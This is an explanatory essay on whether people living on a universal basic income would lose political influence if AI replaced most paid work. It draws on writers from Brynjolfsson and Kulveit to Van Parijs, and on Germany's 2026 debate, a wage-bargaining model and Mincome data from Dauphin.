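# Universal basic income, automation and the loss of political influence

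## What the argument claims

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment that a government makes to every individual, with no means test and no work requirement. Campaigners long presented it mainly as a remedy for poverty or as a simpler kind of welfare. Over the past decade, technology executives have also promoted it as a way to support people who lose their work to machines. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in a 2016 post that he was fairly confident some national version of it would come as technology eliminated traditional jobs. The New Republic quoted that post in *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025) and doubted that a UBI would come about on its own.

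The argument raises a political objection to universal basic income, whereas most objections concern its cost or the fear that people will stop working. People who live on such a payment, and whose labour nobody needs, may lose the means to influence governments and firms. Without that influence, they would be unable to protect the payment when someone with more power wants to reduce it.

### Two payments at the same level

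People often use "basic income" for two different things. A guaranteed minimum income tops people up to a set income and shrinks as they earn more, whereas a UBI stays the same whatever the recipient earns. Suppose a country sets each at $1,000 a month. Leaving taxes aside, three people would fare like this:

| Monthly earnings | UBI payment | Total with UBI | Minimum-income payment | Total with minimum income |
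|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $600 | $1,000 | $1,600 | $400 | $1,000 |
| $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $0 | $4,000 |

The person earning $600 gains nothing from the job under this strict form of minimum income, so many schemes withdraw the payment more slowly. If the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, that person receives $700 and ends up with $1,300, and it reaches zero at earnings of $2,000. Germany's citizens' benefit works roughly this way. OSW (2026), a research institute in Warsaw, describes how the benefit falls as recipients earn more, which weakens their reason to work extra hours.

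A UBI costs far more than a minimum income while most people have jobs. In a town of ten adults, where one earns nothing, one earns $600 a month and eight earn $4,000 each, the UBI costs $10,000 a month and the minimum income $1,400, though taxes on the eight could recover much of the UBI. If none of the ten had any earnings, each scheme would cost $10,000. The choice between them, which matters a good deal now, would hardly matter in a world without work, so the political argument applies to both.

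American trials have mostly paid selected groups no more than about $1,000 a month, as The New Republic pointed out, and that does not replace a wage. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, prefers to speak of a "universal high income". A larger payment would make life without work more comfortable, but it would not solve the political problem, because recipients would still depend on whoever grants it.

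### Bargaining power, participation and influence

Three things run together in this debate, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

Bargaining power against an employer is a worker's ability to get better pay or conditions because the employer would lose something if the worker left or went on strike. Political participation covers voting, campaigning, protesting and other attempts to influence government, whether or not they succeed. Political influence is the effect a group's wishes have on what government does.

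Participation, bargaining power and influence can each exist without the others. A retired teacher who votes in every election participates but has no employer to bargain with, while an engineer with three job offers has plenty of bargaining power and may never vote. Thousands of people can march every weekend for a year without changing the law they oppose, in which case they participate but have no influence.

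Bargaining power and political influence are linked by leverage, the ability to harm a government or firm that ignores one's demands. Bakery workers who strike have leverage over the owner. Railway workers who strike also have leverage over the transport minister, which turns their bargaining power into political influence. The central dispute is whether political influence always needs this kind of leverage, or whether a vote can provide enough influence without it.

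The economic anthropologist Hickel (2026), writing on social media in December, claimed that a basic income in response to mass unemployment would remove people from "what little leverage we have as workers", and that this amounts to losing any control over the direction of civilisation. This moves from a claim about bargaining power to one about political influence. The inference may be sound, but it needs a premise about how political influence depends on bargaining power. Evidence for the opposite view needs the same care. A study might find that cash recipients turn down bad jobs, which bears on bargaining power, or that they vote more often, which bears on participation, but neither finding would show that governments do more of what recipients want.

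### The four links

Laid out in full, the argument is a chain:

1. Automation permanently lowers the demand for most people's labour.
2. Ordinary people had influence because governments and firms needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. The vote and other legal rights do not replace that need.
4. The payment is therefore a grant that can be cut, and its recipients cannot defend it.

Link 1 starts from labour displacement, the loss of paid work because machines or software do it instead. Displacement is old and has not so far left most people without work. Fersen (2026), in *Die Arbeit, die nicht wiederkommt* ("The work that does not come back"), sets out the usual explanation, which is that automation pushes people out of some tasks while new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines. When Mercedes-Benz opened a highly automated assembly hall in 2020, it reported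 a 25 percent gain in efficiency and still planned for more than 1,500 workers there. But new tasks stop making up for the lost ones once machines can do the new tasks more cheaply too. Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI that does most paid tasks better or more cheaply than people, would meet that condition.

This is a much stronger claim than "AI will put many people out of work". Neither a bad recession nor a decade of painful retraining satisfies link 1, because in both cases employers come to need people again. Even forecasts that sound alarming can fall well short of it. Mureithi (2026), in *AI, the Future of Work*, reports that Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's Federal Employment Agency, expects AI to eliminate some 800,000 jobs over 15 years and a similar number to appear.

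Link 2 is the claim that, in the past, people have been useful to the powerful as workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Workers can stop work, which costs the firm money the same day. Soldiers can refuse orders, so a state that relies on large numbers of them has to keep some of their goodwill. The influence of taxpayers is less dramatic but may matter more. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, income taxes on individuals and social security contributions bring in about half of all tax revenue, which gives governments a lasting reason to care about people who earn.

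A Swiss proposal for a basic income illustrates the tax part of the argument. Voters rejected it in 2016, with 77 percent against. Its supporters had suggested 2,500 francs a month for each adult, which the government estimated would cost about 208 billion francs a year, with about 128 billion of that coming out of people's earnings. If automation eliminated those earnings, more than half the funding would disappear. The state would then have to get the money from the owners of the machines, and would depend on them as it now depends on workers.

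In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, warns that a fully automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that trained human soldiers would be more likely to object to. This example fits the military part of the argument, though Amodei does not offer it as an argument about basic income.

Link 3 has a strong and a weak form. The strong form is that the vote gives people no influence without economic leverage. That is hard to believe as a general rule, since pensioners do rather well in many democracies. The weak form is that votes and courts help, but cannot by themselves protect a very large transfer, year after year, against the people who pay for it and own most of what the economy runs on. The argument needs only the weak form, so refuting the strong form does not refute the argument.

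Link 4 depends on the difference between a wage and a grant. An employer who stops paying wages loses the work, and so has a reason to keep paying. A government that stops paying a grant loses no work and risks only the recipients' anger, which by links 2 and 3 can no longer do it much harm. Political scientists and economists call this a commitment problem, meaning that a promise is hard to believe when the promiser can later break it without consequence. A government can also break the promise without abolishing the grant, by letting inflation erode its value, attaching conditions to it, or excluding a group that other voters dislike.

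Hickel calls the payment "crumbs" and describes it as income over which recipients have no direct control. The New Republic made the related complaint that governments must enact a UBI, which takes widespread political support. A frightened electorate that still has jobs might manage to get one enacted, but link 4 concerns the separate problem of keeping a UBI in place for fifty years.

Payments to people without work already draw political attacks. Friedrich Merz, now Germany's chancellor, campaigned in 2025 against the citizens' benefit and promised that abolishing it would save several billion euros. OSW reports that 68 percent of Germans agreed with his party's complaint that the benefit gave unemployed people too little incentive to look for jobs. This is weak support for link 4, because recipients of that benefit are a minority whom working voters can resent, while a UBI goes to everyone,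 and if link 1 holds, most voters would live on it.

One answer to link 4 is that firms will still need ordinary people as customers. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, reports the futurist Martin Ford's argument that if jobs no longer give consumers purchasing power, something else must. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes the former US labour secretary Robert Reich, who hopes that AI's leaders will see how much they need a public able to buy what AI provides. But if governments tax firms to fund the payment, and recipients spend it at the same firms, the firms taken together are giving goods away. A particular shop may gain, and firms with idle factories might be glad of the orders, but this is still a much weaker need than an employer's need for staff.

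### A conditional conclusion and three replies

The conclusion concerns a world in which link 1 holds, so it does not imply that a UBI paid today, to people who mostly have jobs, would weaken anyone. In the argument, people lose leverage because nobody needs their labour, not because they receive the payment, and they would be even worse off with no job and no payment. Someone could therefore accept all four links and favour a UBI, while doubting that it is enough. Hickel goes further and rejects the basic income in favour of collective ownership of AI, but that is a separate step with its own premises.

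Because the argument is conditional, someone who thinks link 1 is improbable has a reason to give the matter low priority, but not yet a reason to think the rest of the chain is mistaken.

Three replies recur, and they dispute different links. Supporters of basic income dispute the last part of link 4, that recipients cannot defend the payment. They answer that a guaranteed income strengthens recipients by giving them time to organise and the freedom to refuse bad terms. Natalie Foster, president of the Economic Security Project, an American group that supports such payments, described it to The New Republic as a trampoline. Economists and ministers who expect retraining and new work to keep people employed deny link 1, and if they are right the other links have nothing to apply to. Others deny link 3, arguing that democratic institutions do not depend on everyone having a job, so elections,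 courts and constitutions would go on protecting people whom no employer needs. Many of them also doubt the history in link 2.

### Who has proposed it in 2026

Amodei gives the fullest statement from industry, with the same condition as link 1. If displacement is large and permanently lowers demand for labour, governments will probably need to provide long-term income support to a large part of the workforce. The mechanisms Amodei names include UBI, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax, and accounts that give every citizen some capital. Measures to keep people in work, such as wage insurance, would come first. Amodei calls enduring job loss a "decent possibility" and wants to prevent it. Amodei also calls for checks on the power of both governments and AI companies, but does not link them to the security of the payment.

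Musk told a White House event in September that AI and robots would most likely bring a universal high income (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). He wants the government to fund it. Altman no longer thinks cash payments are enough and has moved towards giving citizens an ownership stake.

Among governments, the liveliest discussion has been in Germany, though news reports show it to be more cautious than some summaries suggest. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger, a Christian Democrat like Merz, said in March that an unconditional basic income could become part of the answer to AI's upheavals in the labour market. By October he had dropped the term as too loaded but still wanted to examine the concept, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen*. In the same interview he proposed taxing revenue from AI to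 fund retraining and new work. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Wildberger und die KI-Steuer*, reports that on the day the interview was published he told broadcasters he was not talking about new taxes, though he did not rule one out for later.

A journalist asked Merz about basic income at the government's Digital Summit, and Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* of 2 November reports his answer. He said he had always been somewhat reserved on the subject and saw many disadvantages, but that AI would change working life so fundamentally that Germans would have to think about many of these aspects in the coming years. The newspaper's headline presented him as sympathetic, and Mureithi, writing for the Basic Income Earth Network, an international charity, took him to have said that the question deserves serious consideration. His actual words commit him to less. The newspaper was surprised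 that he did not simply say no, which is his party's line.

On 1 December Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wildberger erwartet kräftigen Wachstumsschub durch KI* reported the minister's latest position, that the debate is premature. He says Germany must first use AI to create growth, then spend the growth on helping people through the change, and only then consider instruments such as a basic income. Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, a German basic income organisation, wants the payment in place before any crisis in the labour market. If the four links hold, the order matters, because under Wildberger's sequence people would ask for the payment after losing their work, when they would have the least leverage to get it or set its terms.

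## The case that people without work lose influence

### From bargaining power to the social contract

The fear that people living on a basic income would be too weak to defend it predates ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson, an economist who directs a research centre on the digital economy at Stanford, set it out in *The Turing Trap* (2022), starting from the difference between augmentation and automation. A bulldozer augments a worker who used to have a shovel, so employers will pay that worker more. A machine that does the whole job reduces what employers will pay the worker. Brynjolfsson thought that engineers, managers and lawmakers all leaned too far towards automation.

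He uses the theory of incomplete contracts to connect wages to power. No contract covers everything, so when something unexpected happens, whoever controls an asset the others cannot do without has more bargaining power, and so gets more money and a say in decisions. For most of history, one such asset was know-how. Nobody could confiscate it from people's minds, and no one person had enough of it to run even a medium-sized business, so a great many people each had a little power. Once the know-how is in software, a firm can own and copy it, and power becomes concentrated.

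Brynjolfsson accepts that the output of a fully automated economy could be shared widely, but argues that the recipients would be "in a weak bargaining position to prevent a change in the distribution". He calls the result the Turing trap, a stable situation in which people without power cannot improve their lot.

His evidence is a precedent from free trade. Economists recommended opening markets and compensating the workers who lost by it. The markets opened, the winners gained power, and they went back on the compensation. This supports the claim that promises of redistribution often fail. It is weaker support for the claim that people without work lose influence, because the losers' anger helped produce a populist backlash and new tariffs.

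A year later *The benevolence of the butcher*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long debated the risks of advanced AI, shifted the argument from workers' bargaining power to whether anyone would need them. The title refers to Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the butcher's self-interest, not his kindness. The post argues that machines have so far made workers' labour more valuable but still depended on it, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any mental task a person can, would remove the need for it. It describes a scenario in which 10,000 people own all the automated production and trade only with one another, because nobody else has anything they want. Sam Altman had proposed taxing capital and paying everyone an income from the proceeds, but the post objects that this would leave people relying on the owners'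 benevolence.

Critics in the comments objected that states collect taxes by threatening force, so nobody has to rely on the kindness of firms, and that citizens of a democracy direct the state by voting. They added that owners depend on the law too, because nearly everything they have is a legal title that they expect police and courts to uphold. The author replied that inertia might keep institutions going for a while after the mutual need behind them ended, until people in power found out what they could get away with. One critic doubted that American democracy survives mainly because workers receive about 60 percent of national income rather than zero. Neither side had evidence on that point, and much of the later debate depends on it.

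Both works leave some doubt about whether a payment would come at all. But *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, which Rudolf Laine published as L Rudolf L (2024), assumes that AI does nearly all paid work and that governments bring in a UBI. Laine gives three reasons why states are generous: moral beliefs have changed since the Enlightenment, rich countries can afford help that poor ones could not, and strong states since the industrial revolution have needed skilled and fairly free people. He argues that AI would increase wealth and affect moral beliefs unpredictably, but would end the state's need for such people. UBI recipients would then depend on goodwill, which Laine advises locking in while people still have leverage.

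Laine also argues that AI would let wealth achieve more than it does now, while most people would lose their main source of power. At present, rich people often fail to turn money into results because talented people are scarce, hard to recognise and attached to their own ideas. With AI, anyone who could pay for the chips could copy an AI researcher. Laine doubts that politics would close the gap, and cites *The Great Leveler*, a history of inequality in which the large reductions all followed total war, revolution, state collapse or pandemic.

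In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extended the argument to culture and to government as a whole. They distinguish explicit control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, from the implicit pressure that comes from institutions needing people to function. They claim that this implicit pressure is a large part of what keeps institutions responsive to people. The claim is hard to test, and they partly admit this when they write that the importance of the pressure is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence". In their scenario, competition is enough to erode people's influence without any AI system rebelling or seizing power, because firms and ministries that keep people in the loop lose ground to those that do not.

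The argument's best-known name comes from *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays published in April 2025. The term is modelled on the resource curse, the partly disputed finding that resource-rich countries do worse in growth, welfare or democracy. Drago and Laine argue that powerful actors look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. When AI brings in the money, the first reason disappears. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil runs out and needs workers to pump it, whereas AI keeps improving and would replace the workers too.

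By January 2026 Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, had taken up the idea. He writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the economy's need for the whole population, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if people lose that leverage. He does not develop the mechanism, noting that others have, and focuses instead on the size of fortunes. John D. Rockefeller's wealth was about 2 percent of American output. Elon Musk's, roughly $700 billion when Amodei was writing, had already passed that share, and Amodei thinks AI could produce personal fortunes well into the trillions. With that much money, a few people could steer policy simply by spending.

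In the same essay, Amodei warns billionaires that if they do not back a well-made tax, they will get a bad one "designed by a mob". This warning is credible only while ordinary people have enough political influence to get such a tax passed, and Amodei predicts that they may lose that influence. The two claims are compatible if the warning is about the next few years and the prediction is about later.

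### Schools, strikes and taxes

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, an Oxford economics paper, Carvalho (2025) argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power partly because riots and strikes would have stopped production, and that they supported public education and health care because they needed skilled, healthy workers. If AI and robots did the work instead, Carvalho sees no material reason for elites to keep paying for schools and clinics, or to support a UBI.

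A common objection is that parents will always want a human teacher for their children. Drago and Laine agree, but ask who would pay for the school once the parents have no earnings and neither the state nor any employer gains from what the children learn.

Economists have good evidence that educated workers produce more, but it is an inference that governments run schools mainly for that reason. Care for the very old doesn't fit that inference well, since no government expects a financial return on a hip replacement at ninety. Votes must explain some of that spending, and so must the fact that today's workers expect to grow old themselves. A world without workers would lack that link between generations.

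The claim about strikes needs much less inference. If AI does nearly all paid work better or more cheaply, it follows almost by definition that workers cannot hurt an employer by withdrawing their labour, because the employer does not want it. The effect during the transition is less obvious. Amodei describes how farm machinery for a long time made the remaining human tasks more valuable, because one person doing the last tenth of a job could now produce ten times as much. By the same logic, a small group doing the last step that machines cannot do might for some years be able to stop an entire industry, before machines take over that step too.

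The leverage that unions once had could also pass to AI suppliers. Carvalho points out that if most firms come to run on a few AI systems, the companies that supply those systems can use this leverage more thoroughly than unions did. They could deny service to a disfavoured firm or a whole country, or wait until a customer had dismissed its staff and rebuilt its operations around AI, and then raise the price.

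The argument's most testable prediction concerns taxation. Brynjolfsson compares two businesses that each make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none. Both may pay the same corporate tax, but only the first brings in payroll taxes and its employees' income taxes. If businesses without employees become more common, governments will have to raise money elsewhere and will have less reason to care whether people are employed. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether the revenues of rich countries start to resemble those of oil producers, which they say would show that the curse they describe is taking hold. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country, whereas oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

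Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded by taxes depends on its citizens' productivity and cooperation, since most tax systems rely on people complying without much coercion. Carvalho expects that a government funded by AI profits would have to strike a deal with the companies that make them, giving those companies a say in what the state finances. He also describes a family that owns a car factory and pays corporate tax on its profits, payroll tax on its household staff and consumption tax on its shopping. If the family converted the factory to make robots that cook, clean and grow food on its own land, no sale would take place and those taxes would have nothing to fall on. A tax on the land or the robots would still reach the family, so the example shows only that some taxes would stop working.

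*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text by which companies bill the use of their models, argues that legislators should pass such a tax before governments lose their incentive to do so. It also retells the argument crudely, and wrongly says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Drago and Laine themselves cite Oman as a place where public services grew quickly.

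### Soldiers, officials and rival states

All governments, including dictatorships, have needed people to carry out their orders. Kulveit and colleagues see two protections in this. A ruler cannot do too much harm to the part of the population that soldiers and police come from, because the security forces could overthrow the government or stand aside while others did. Individuals can also refuse a particular order. Automated forces would weaken both protections and make it harder for people who have lost all other leverage to take to the streets as a last resort.

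Carvalho cites data on this mechanism. Beraja and three fellow economists found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that the purchases reduce unrest. This is decent evidence that AI can make protest less damaging to a government. It doesn't show whether governments then cut benefits, and it comes from an autocracy, where protest matters more because elections don't.

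Officials matter as well as soldiers, because they interpret rules, delay them and sometimes leak them. Kulveit and colleagues observe that AI systems, if rulers can control them, would not build their own power base or object on grounds of conscience, which makes them attractive to the governments most likely to misuse them. Human officials can also explain their decisions when questioned, while citizens might need more AI to review an AI system's decisions.

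Even Laine is unsure how far all this would favour those already in power. A commander of automated forces would need fewer people to go along with a coup, but would also have tighter control over who could issue orders. Laine acknowledges that these effects pull in different directions. Critics of *The benevolence of the butcher* similarly argued that an army that reliably obeys its formal chain of command could just as well be one that reliably obeys an elected government.

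The remaining mechanism, rivalry between states, is meant to apply even to a well-intentioned government. Drago and Laine argue that if a country paid its citizens generously, the money would come from taxing its AI companies, so the country might fall behind a rival that spent the same money on chips and power stations. They draw on a theoretical model in which states cannot freely choose their form of society because they have to survive competition with others. Their example is bronze, which was so scarce that only a small warrior elite could fight with it. Cheap iron later put weapons in the hands of whole armies, power spread out, and inequality fell.

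This argument is an inference from a model and a few historical cases, and its strength depends on how large the payment is relative to the economy. In *Why Universal Basic Income might not be the answer*, Acemoglu (2019) put the cost of $1,000 a month for every American at around $4 trillion a year, about a fifth of the country's output at the time. In an economy ten times as large, the same payment would take a fiftieth. That would put a state at only a small disadvantage against its rivals, and many countries already spend a larger share on pensions. Laine's essay gives a more extreme calculation, in which American billionaires' wealth doubles sixteen times and a gift of 1 percent of it could then provide the equivalent of $500,000 for every person on Earth. Rivalry therefore gives a state a reason to resist a payment that keeps pace with growth, but much less reason to abolish one that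 stays fixed as the economy grows.

### No payment, or a payment without a say

The mechanisms support two predictions that writers on the subject tend to treat as one. The first is that the payment never arrives, or stays so small that it barely keeps people alive. This happens in Carvalho's scenario and in the worst case in *The Intelligence Curse*. Drago and Laine give a practical reason as well as a political one. They think AI will displace office workers first, but growth won't be fast enough to pay for a widespread UBI until there are general-purpose robots. Until then, governments would have to pay for it when their debts are already high and the US Social Security retirement trust fund is due to run out in 2033.

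In the other prediction the payment is generous and people live well but have no influence over what happens next. Laine's best case is a much richer, more unequal and static version of Norway, where everyone is comfortable but nobody without inherited capital can change anything beyond their own social circle. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. They say it could look like prosperity, with low crime, efficient public services and fast growth, and that elections might well continue. They regard it as an enormous loss even if living standards never fall, because people would no longer decide what the economy is for.

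State redistribution makes their second case worse in one respect. People who live on the payment have lost their economic influence over the government, and "the state would now have gained economic leverage over humans". They could no longer hold a tax strike, and a government that wanted to quieten a troublesome region could withhold that region's payments for a month.

It matters which of the two predictions an author is making, because different facts count against each. A country that enacted a decent UBI during mass unemployment would refute the first but not the second. The first is also harder to believe of a democracy where a majority has just lost its work, is angry and can still vote. A UBI that has been in place for thirty years, in a country where few people remember having bargaining power, is a better test of the argument.

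The comfortable case could also turn into the miserable one without anyone deciding it should. Kulveit and colleagues describe AI-run businesses bidding against households for land, energy and raw materials. Necessities would become more expensive even as the economy grew and other things, such as entertainment, became almost free. A payment of $1,000 a month would then buy less food and housing each year. Recipients would have to win an increase every few years just to maintain their standard of living, and without influence that is harder than blocking a cut.

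### Where the authors allow exceptions

None of these writers thinks the outcome is certain. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, meaning an unlikely outcome serious enough to plan for. Amodei says only that the social contract "may stop working". Brynjolfsson, whose paper is the mildest, believes that societies can avoid the trap by steering research and tax policy towards tools that make people more productive.

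The exception that Drago and Laine take most seriously is a country that was already a strong democracy before the money arrived. They accept that Norway escaped the resource curse through good government alone, and cite research finding that countries which were already fairly democratic when they struck oil did not become less so. They doubt that many countries could copy this. They also hold that "institutional solutions alone won't be stable", because the incentives would continually undermine the institutions, so they put more hope in technology that keeps people economically useful. Their argument against relying on institutions is the weakest step in their case. If prior democracy protected countries from the effects of oil, the natural first guess is that it would protect them from those of AI too. Drago and Laine respond by listing differences between oil and AI, but they give no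 example of a strong democracy that gave way.

Drago and Laine also accept that autocrats who fear a revolt sometimes buy off their people with welfare, but they argue that a government with advanced surveillance and drones would have little reason to fear one. Laine calls democracy the best thing people have on their side, but writes that only about 13 percent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy. The argument that people without work lose influence is easier to make for everyone else.

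Carvalho, writing just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model at low cost, concedes that the leading companies would lose much of their power to coerce if anyone could build and run advanced AI. He does not think this would protect people without capital, because employers would still have no use for their labour, however many companies sold the AI that replaced them.

### The complaint that a basic income pacifies people

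Some critics reach a similar conclusion without assuming that work will disappear. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, wrote in 2019 that there was no evidence it would do so any time soon. He objected to UBI as something "parachuted from above" to calm discontent, and compared it to the bread and circuses of the Roman and Byzantine empires. Like Hickel, whose politics are well to his left, he used the word "crumbs". The modern welfare state, by contrast, grew out of demands and protests by ordinary people, who became more active in politics by making them.

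The writers on AI attribute the loss of influence to the loss of work, whereas Acemoglu holds that the payment itself would help to keep people quiet. If he is right, the effect should appear even where people have jobs, so his claim is easier to test, but he does not test it. He also does not explain why a guaranteed minimum income, which he prefers because it costs far less, would pacify people any less than a UBI. Both are government payments, and either could come from a popular campaign or from a minister's office.

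Technology executives who propose a UBI treat automation as inevitable and discuss only how to compensate the people it displaces, according to Liu, a researcher at Harvard Law School. In *Beyond Redistribution*, a post for the Law and Political Economy Project, a network of left-leaning legal scholars, Liu replies that managers choose which tasks to automate. Shops installed self-checkout machines to shift work on to customers, and Amazon automates its warehouses partly to control its workforce. A state that supports the displaced workers takes on the social cost of those choices without changing who owns the technology.

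Liu also argues that firms might automate more aggressively if they knew the state would look after the people they dismissed. That is plausible, but the post gives no evidence for it, and stores introduced the self-checkout machines without any such promise. Her stronger argument is that workers have some say over technology now, through unions and because firms still need them, and that a campaign asking only for money later would draw attention away from that say and leave it unused. She grants that a UBI would reduce inequality and help people who lose their income.

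Bryson (2025), in *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, comes closest to joining the two lines of criticism. Joanna Bryson, who teaches the ethics and politics of AI at the Hertie School in Berlin, suspects that some technologists like basic income because they think most people's efforts are not worth much. They may also see that whoever pays can "cut off the spigot". She thinks people are secure when others depend on them, as employers or for their skills. Cutting people off from the economy therefore makes them "expendable, at least in the eyes of tyrants". Her post is short, and its remarks about motives are guesswork. She prefers higher minimum wages, so that more people have money to hire one another. That is a reasonable policy while employers need workers, but if AI could do the same work for less, a higher minimum wage would give employers another reason to switch to it.

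Some of Acemoglu's points support the opposite case. He says that a UBI would be better than mass impoverishment if those were the only choices, and that it could create a new constituency to challenge the influence of big money in politics. He mentions studies of cash-transfer programmes in developing countries, which found that the money can give women and other marginalised groups more power.

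## The case that a guaranteed income strengthens its recipients

Acemoglu's remark that cash can give people more power is the central claim of a literature on basic income that began long before the current worries about AI. Its writers, mostly left-wing philosophers and sociologists, want a UBI because it would let people refuse things such as a bad job, a bad marriage or the conditions that a benefits office attaches to its money.

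### The freedom to refuse

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs has done the most to develop the idea. He separates the formal right to do something from real freedom, which also requires the means to do it. Anyone may legally quit a job, but a person with no savings who quits will soon be unable to pay the rent. Van Parijs and the political scientist Yannick Vanderborght surveyed the subject in *Basic Income* (2017) and answered four of its critics in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?* (2019). They argue that most of what people earn in a rich country is a gift, largely from earlier generations, and that it is shared very unequally. They conclude that everyone should get the largest unconditional payment the economy can sustain. They would not judge the policy by poverty rates alone, because poverty lines measure income but not leisure, power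 or freedom of choice.

Karl Widerquist, an American political philosopher, gave the idea its slogan in a 2013 book that defines freedom as the power to say no. In *The Voluntary-Participation Ideal*, he describes participation in today's economies as mandatory, because people without property must take the wages and bosses on offer or become homeless. If everyone had a UBI large enough to live on, employers would have to attract staff with the prospect of luxuries.

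Widerquist also answers the complaint that recipients contribute nothing. In his example, castaways on an island need a well, and one of them, Mr Howell, digs it alone in return for more land than the rest. He says the others have contributed too, because they make do with less land. This reasoning would still apply if machines dug every well, but it is an argument that people have a right to the payment, which doesn't mean they could enforce that right.

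The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit starts from another idea of freedom in *A Republican Right to Basic Income?* (2007). In the republican tradition, which goes back to Rome, people are unfree if somebody else can interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. A slave with a kind master is therefore still unfree. Workers who cannot afford to quit are in a milder version of the same position, since their employer may treat them well but does not have to. Officials who run conditional benefits can dominate claimants in a similar way, and *Would a Universal Basic Income Advance Republican Liberty?* (2025) reports that this has led some republicans to favour a UBI.

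Pettit's standard also applies to the payment. If a government could cut it at will, recipients would depend on the state instead of an employer, which is the danger Kulveit and colleagues describe.

None of these arguments depends on work disappearing. Van Parijs and Vanderborght stress that their case does not rest on robots suddenly taking tens of millions of jobs, and they doubt such predictions. They expect a UBI to change the terms on which people work, which requires that employers still want to hire them.

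### One wage bargain

A simple model of a wage negotiation makes the mechanism clearer. Suppose a worker would produce p dollars a month for an employer. If they cannot agree on a wage, the worker gets b dollars a month from odd jobs or family. The government pays the worker U dollars a month either way. Suppose also that the value of income to the worker grows with its logarithm, so an extra dollar matters less the more the worker has, and going from $500 to $1,000 is worth as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000.

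If they agree on a wage w, the employer gains p − w and the worker gains ln(w + U) − ln(b + U). The mathematician John Nash proposed a standard way to model two equally strong bargainers, which is to pick the wage that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. That wage satisfies

(p − w) / (w + U) = ln((w + U) / (b + U))

The equation has no tidy solution, but trial and error gives these monthly figures:

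| Worker's output (p) | Income without the job (b) | Wage with no payment | Wage with a $1,000 payment | Employer's loss if the worker then refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $500 | $1,770 | $1,970 | $2,030 |
| $4,000 | $100 | $1,160 | $1,660 | $2,340 |
| $600 | $500 | $549 | $550 | $50 |

In the top row, the payment raises the wage by about $200. Without the payment, a failed negotiation cuts the worker's monthly income from $1,770 to $500, a fall of more than 70 percent. With it, income falls by about half, from $2,970 to $1,500, so the worker can hold out for more. The worker in the middle row, who has almost nothing else to live on, gains the most.

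The worker receives the $1,000 with or without the job, so it affects the bargain only because money matters less to people who have more of it. If every dollar mattered equally, the wage would be halfway between p and b whatever the government paid. In the top row that midpoint is $2,250, and a larger payment moves the wage towards it but never past it.

For the worker who produces only $600, the ceiling is $550 and the wage starts at $549, so the payment raises the wage by about 75 cents. This worker is much better off with the payment and can easily afford to refuse the job, but the refusal costs the employer only $50 a month. How much a refusal achieves depends on how much the employer needs the work.

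Labour-replacing AI would put most people in the bottom row, because no employer would pay a person more than the price of a machine that does the same job. If a worker's output were worth less than what they could get without the job, no wage would be acceptable to both sides, so the worker would have no job offer to refuse.

In the model, it also matters that the payment is unconditional. If the government paid the $1,000 only to people in work, the worker in the top row would lose both wage and payment by refusing. The wage would then fall from $1,770 to about $1,070, and the employer would in effect keep $700 of the government's money. David Calnitsky, a sociologist at Western University, draws the same distinction with a different argument in *Debating Basic Income* (2017). He calls the US Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes only to people with earnings, a subsidy to employers, because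 it draws more people into work and so lowers wages. Even a small unconditional payment, he argues, lets people be a little pickier about jobs.

### Wage offers in Dauphin

Some critics on the left expect any guaranteed income to lower wages, because employers would know that the state was topping up workers' pay. They often cite English poor relief of the late eighteenth century. Calnitsky (2016), in *When Poverty Disappears*, tested the idea with records from Mincome, a three-year experiment in Manitoba, Canada, in the 1970s.

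Mincome was a guaranteed minimum income, not a UBI. A family of four with no earnings could receive $19,500 a year in 2014 dollars, with no requirement to work. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned and reached zero at $39,000. American experiments of the period paid scattered households, too few to affect local wages. In contrast, every resident of Dauphin, a town of about 8,900 people, could join Mincome, and at least 18 percent of people in the town and the surrounding district received money at some point.

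The researchers mailed a questionnaire to every business in Dauphin and in seven comparison towns in November 1974, before the payments began, and again in late August 1975. They dropped the survey when they ran short of money, and the completed forms stayed in archive boxes until Calnitsky scanned them. He had 1,447 usable replies, 292 of them from Dauphin.

| | Dauphin | Comparison towns |
|---|---|---|
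| Median wage in advertised vacancies | up 22 percent | no change |
| Median wage of new recruits | up 18 percent | up 12 percent |
| Firms that had received job applications | 54 percent, then 42 percent | about 55 percent both times |
| Firms that had hired nobody | 56 percent, then 73 percent | 63 percent, then 61 percent |
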